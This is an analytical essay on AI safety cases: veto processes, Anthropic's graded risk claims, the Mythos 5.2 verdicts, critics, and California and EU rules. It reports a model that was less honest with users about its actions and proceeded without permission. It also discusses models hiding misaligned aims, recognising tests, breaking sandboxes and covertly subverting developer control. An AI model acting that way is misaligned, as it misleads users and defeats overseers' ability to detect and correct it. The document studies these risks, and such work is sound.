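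In OpenAI's approval process for training runs, another staff member writes a dissent to the finished safety case that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training"). The training team must answer the dissent. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists these leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. The last row of the pump's limitation statement likewise lists what would void the result.

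Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group only made recommendations, which the company's leadership could reject. A veto is much stronger, but all three people who hold it are senior managers of the same company. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. The board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation has a safety committee that can halt releases. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice.

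OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the whole path to public release, including the stages after training, which the September guidelines do not cover. There is a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from there to the public. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. As people start to use the model and it gains more access, preventing harm depends more on alignment and system-level controls. OpenAI collects further evidence of alignment along the way, but the case for public release still depends heavily on alignment, which is very hard to test.

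Safety reviews can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest with users about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A bad test result is enough to cancel a release, but the decision is harder when the results are good.

### How Anthropic words its confidence

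Anthropic's statements are easier to compare because the company has published a series of risk reports. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) also stated that most of the evidence described the situation up to 20 August.

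Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It is reassuring that the rating can go up as well as down. But readers can't tell whether "low" means twice the earlier risk or a hundred times as much.

Anthropic built the August argument from eight claims about misalignment, which here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend:

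| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
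| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

Seven of the eight claims include a word of degree. The exception is the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to saying that Anthropic has thought of the ways things could go wrong. The matching claim for the infusion pump is that the list of overdose causes is complete, which the stuck key disproved. It would be natural to hedge the threat modelling claim at least as much as the others.

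The third claim shows why the graded words need more explanation. Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, none of which supports more than "unlikely" by itself. The alignment tests and experience with earlier models each support "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each support "somewhat unlikely".

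Several weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but how strong depends on whether they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance and "somewhat unlikely" a 30% chance. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for diverse evidence multiplies the doubts:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0009

The combined doubt is about 1 in 1,000 if the four lines of evidence are independent. If they all share the same blind spot, the cautious choice is to count only the strongest line, which leaves a doubt of 1 in 10. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure. A shared blind spot is a real possibility, because a model that hides its aims well would look fine in the alignment tests, and earlier models that hid theirs would have given Anthropic the same good experience.

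Anthropic lists four limitations of this argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These are proper defeaters because a reader can see which claims each would damage. But they would apply to nearly any advanced model, so they don't help much to compare models. The list would be more useful if Anthropic also stated which claim would fail, and how much the verdict would change, should one of these possibilities turn out to be true.

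The August report also contains a correction unrelated to misaligned models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. No evaluation of a model or a filter would have revealed that the filters were off. As with the libcrux proofs that the default settings skipped, everybody assumed that a safeguard was running because it existed.

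Such a report also goes out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the report covers events only up to 15 July 2026, a month before publication, and that a month now seems a long time.

### Three verdicts on Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evidence from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model.

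Teams of experts used the model for 16 hours on test projects. On a project about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 on a project about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas.

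thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have changed it. This is a good question. The feasibility scores favour Anthropic's conclusion, while the time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next. If the company does not say beforehand which of these measures decides the matter, it can choose after seeing them. It had come closer to answering the question in its earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic included a section on observations that could change its assessment.

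Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its use of Mythos 5.2 doubled the pace of its AI research. A few days earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. The 95% interval ran from 1.62 to 2.28, and when METR fitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. thezvi concludes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a factor of two.

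METR's estimate describes a newer internal model, so it does not directly refute Anthropic. But the two models are fairly close in ability, and the estimate leaves about a one-in-three chance of a doubling, which makes it a poor basis for a firm "no". The threshold also applies if Anthropic *expects* such a speed-up. One day after the release, the company stated in its S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Someone who read only the system card would not have known this.

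The third verdict, on misalignment, stayed at "low". Anthropic went through the eight August claims and recorded what had changed, rather than writing a new argument. The new model's greater abilities weakened part of the evidence for the third and fourth claims, but the company kept its conclusions because it considered them overdetermined (supported by more evidence than they needed). It also reported that the model suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

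Recording only the changes saves readers a great deal of time. thezvi likes the format but fears that Anthropic will dismiss each small change until the argument no longer holds. An argument can lose some support and still hold if it has more than it needs, but Anthropic did not state how much extra support its argument had, so outsiders cannot tell when the extra is gone.

The table compares three of Anthropic's statements:

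| Claim | Scope | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk in high-stakes settings is low | Anthropic's models, with evidence up to 15 July 2026 | One word, "low" | Any of four general limitations |
| Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold | One model, mainly in 16-hour expert trials | A yes-or-no verdict | Unclear |
| Using Mythos 5.2 does not double the pace of research | Anthropic's own research | "We believe" | A speed-up of two or more, observed or expected |

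The only claim with a number in it, the one about research speed, is also the one that outsiders managed to dispute. A company that wants to avoid arguments therefore has a reason to keep its claims vague.

### The critics

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most claims by AI companies about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She worries that the debate about auditing safety cases is premature, because the evidence to audit hardly exists. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge it for themselves and see which investigators do good work.

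She helped write METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, so she is recommending the kind of work she does. She admits that even this investigation was published without its prompts or code. The dispute about research speed supports her view, since it was possible only because METR published an interval and not just a verdict. But it also required a precise claim. Asking companies for exact claims complements asking them for evidence, because investigators know what to look for when a claim is exact.

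The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI have borrowed the name of an established method without much of its content. Most published examples start from a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. In aviation, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step in showing this.

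They also found errors in how people construct the arguments. One published template uses evidence to directly support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting what was measured to that claim. Another influential paper recommended reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave had proposed replacing safety cases with them, and that proposal was rejected.

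OpenAI's guidelines, which came later, address part of this criticism because they cover decisions made during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate cases for separate stages, since a decision in one stage affects the risks in the next. A safety case for reinforcement learning alone is open to that objection. They also disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable models. They argue that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the organisation that runs it.

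According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in the autumn of 2026. He criticised its culture, arguing that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release. His opinion of the tests carries some weight because describing them was his job.

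The York researchers propose restoring the missing parts: a systematic search for hazards, decisions about how to reduce each one, and a case that developers keep up to date from the first design until they withdraw the system. Habli and other colleagues had already outlined an overall structure in the 2025 BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It weighs safety against other ethical concerns, connects the evidence about a model to the system and setting in which people use it, and follows established safety practice.

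It is uncertain how well this practice transfers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers draw a boundary around the system and then argue that it is safe under particular conditions, usually when people use it as intended. Long, a doctoral student in the same York community, thinks that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. If he is right that the questions are unsolved, developers have a reason to write them into the safety case as open defeaters, which they can do without answering them first.

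### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) lets developers choose their own methods but requires them to describe those methods. As passed, its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

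None of these duties requires a company to state how confident it is. The closest rule to a limit on claims bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says the law is meant to produce evidence that later policy can use. Companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and government bodies get some power to check those disclosures. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. This matters because a framework that promises only to "assess risks appropriately" would be hard to violate.

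The European Union asks for much more about uncertainty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to:

- estimate how likely and how severe each systemic (roughly, large-scale) risk is;
- set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, such as evaluators who failed to bring out a model's full abilities;
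- justify to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable, with details of the margin;
- state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

The fourth duty requires signatories to answer the question that thezvi asked about Anthropic's biology verdict. The public may never see their answers, because the full report goes to the AI Office and companies publish at most a summary.

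Neither the California law nor the EU code limits the level of safety that a developer may claim from a given kind of evidence. The safety margin is the closest thing to such a limit, but each company proposes its own. Unlike a nuclear developer, an AI developer could therefore in principle claim any level of safety it can defend.

The document a company writes to comply with the law may also be narrower than its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both sets of rules, applies to the company's released models and only in some cases to models it uses internally. The advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for a compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary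 for flexibility. To know what a company has promised, readers therefore need to check which of its documents a claim comes from.

### What outside reviewers see and may publish

Anthropic published its 2025 pilot report together with a review by its own staff and another by METR. The public version leaves out some passages to protect security or commercial secrets. METR saw the full text, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is sensible because a reviewer who has seen the redacted evidence can tell readers something about it that they can't judge for themselves.

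The practice has been inconsistent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could request an outside review of the August 2026 report, but according to thezvi it had not done so. METR has since questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk is low. Such a review is more informative than a simple endorsement because it assesses the conclusion separately from the argument for it.

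METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain about this. Some of the supporting evidence came from Anthropic, such as a report that the model solved most of a set of internal research tasks. METR labelled this evidence as the company's, which keeps readers from mistaking it for independent agreement. That mistake was easy to make with the Boeing 787 battery documents.

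OpenAI went a step further on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
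| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo, one of the assessors, can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors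 can ask to speak to others, that there are no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Contact with staff is worth debating because conversations can reveal assumptions that nobody noticed when writing the documents. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

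Money can also limit a review, so IEEE 1012 includes financial independence among its conditions. thezvi thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. But he also mentions a report that Goodfire rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Readers could weigh a published assessment more easily if it stated who paid for it.

Apollo has negotiated the clearest rules on publication. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo may tell readers how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish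 it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object that the overall structure still makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion (covertly undermining the developer's control): that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are far easier to test than "the risk is low". One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. Finding no attempts would support that claim only to the extent that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable, because otherwise an attempt could go unnoticed.
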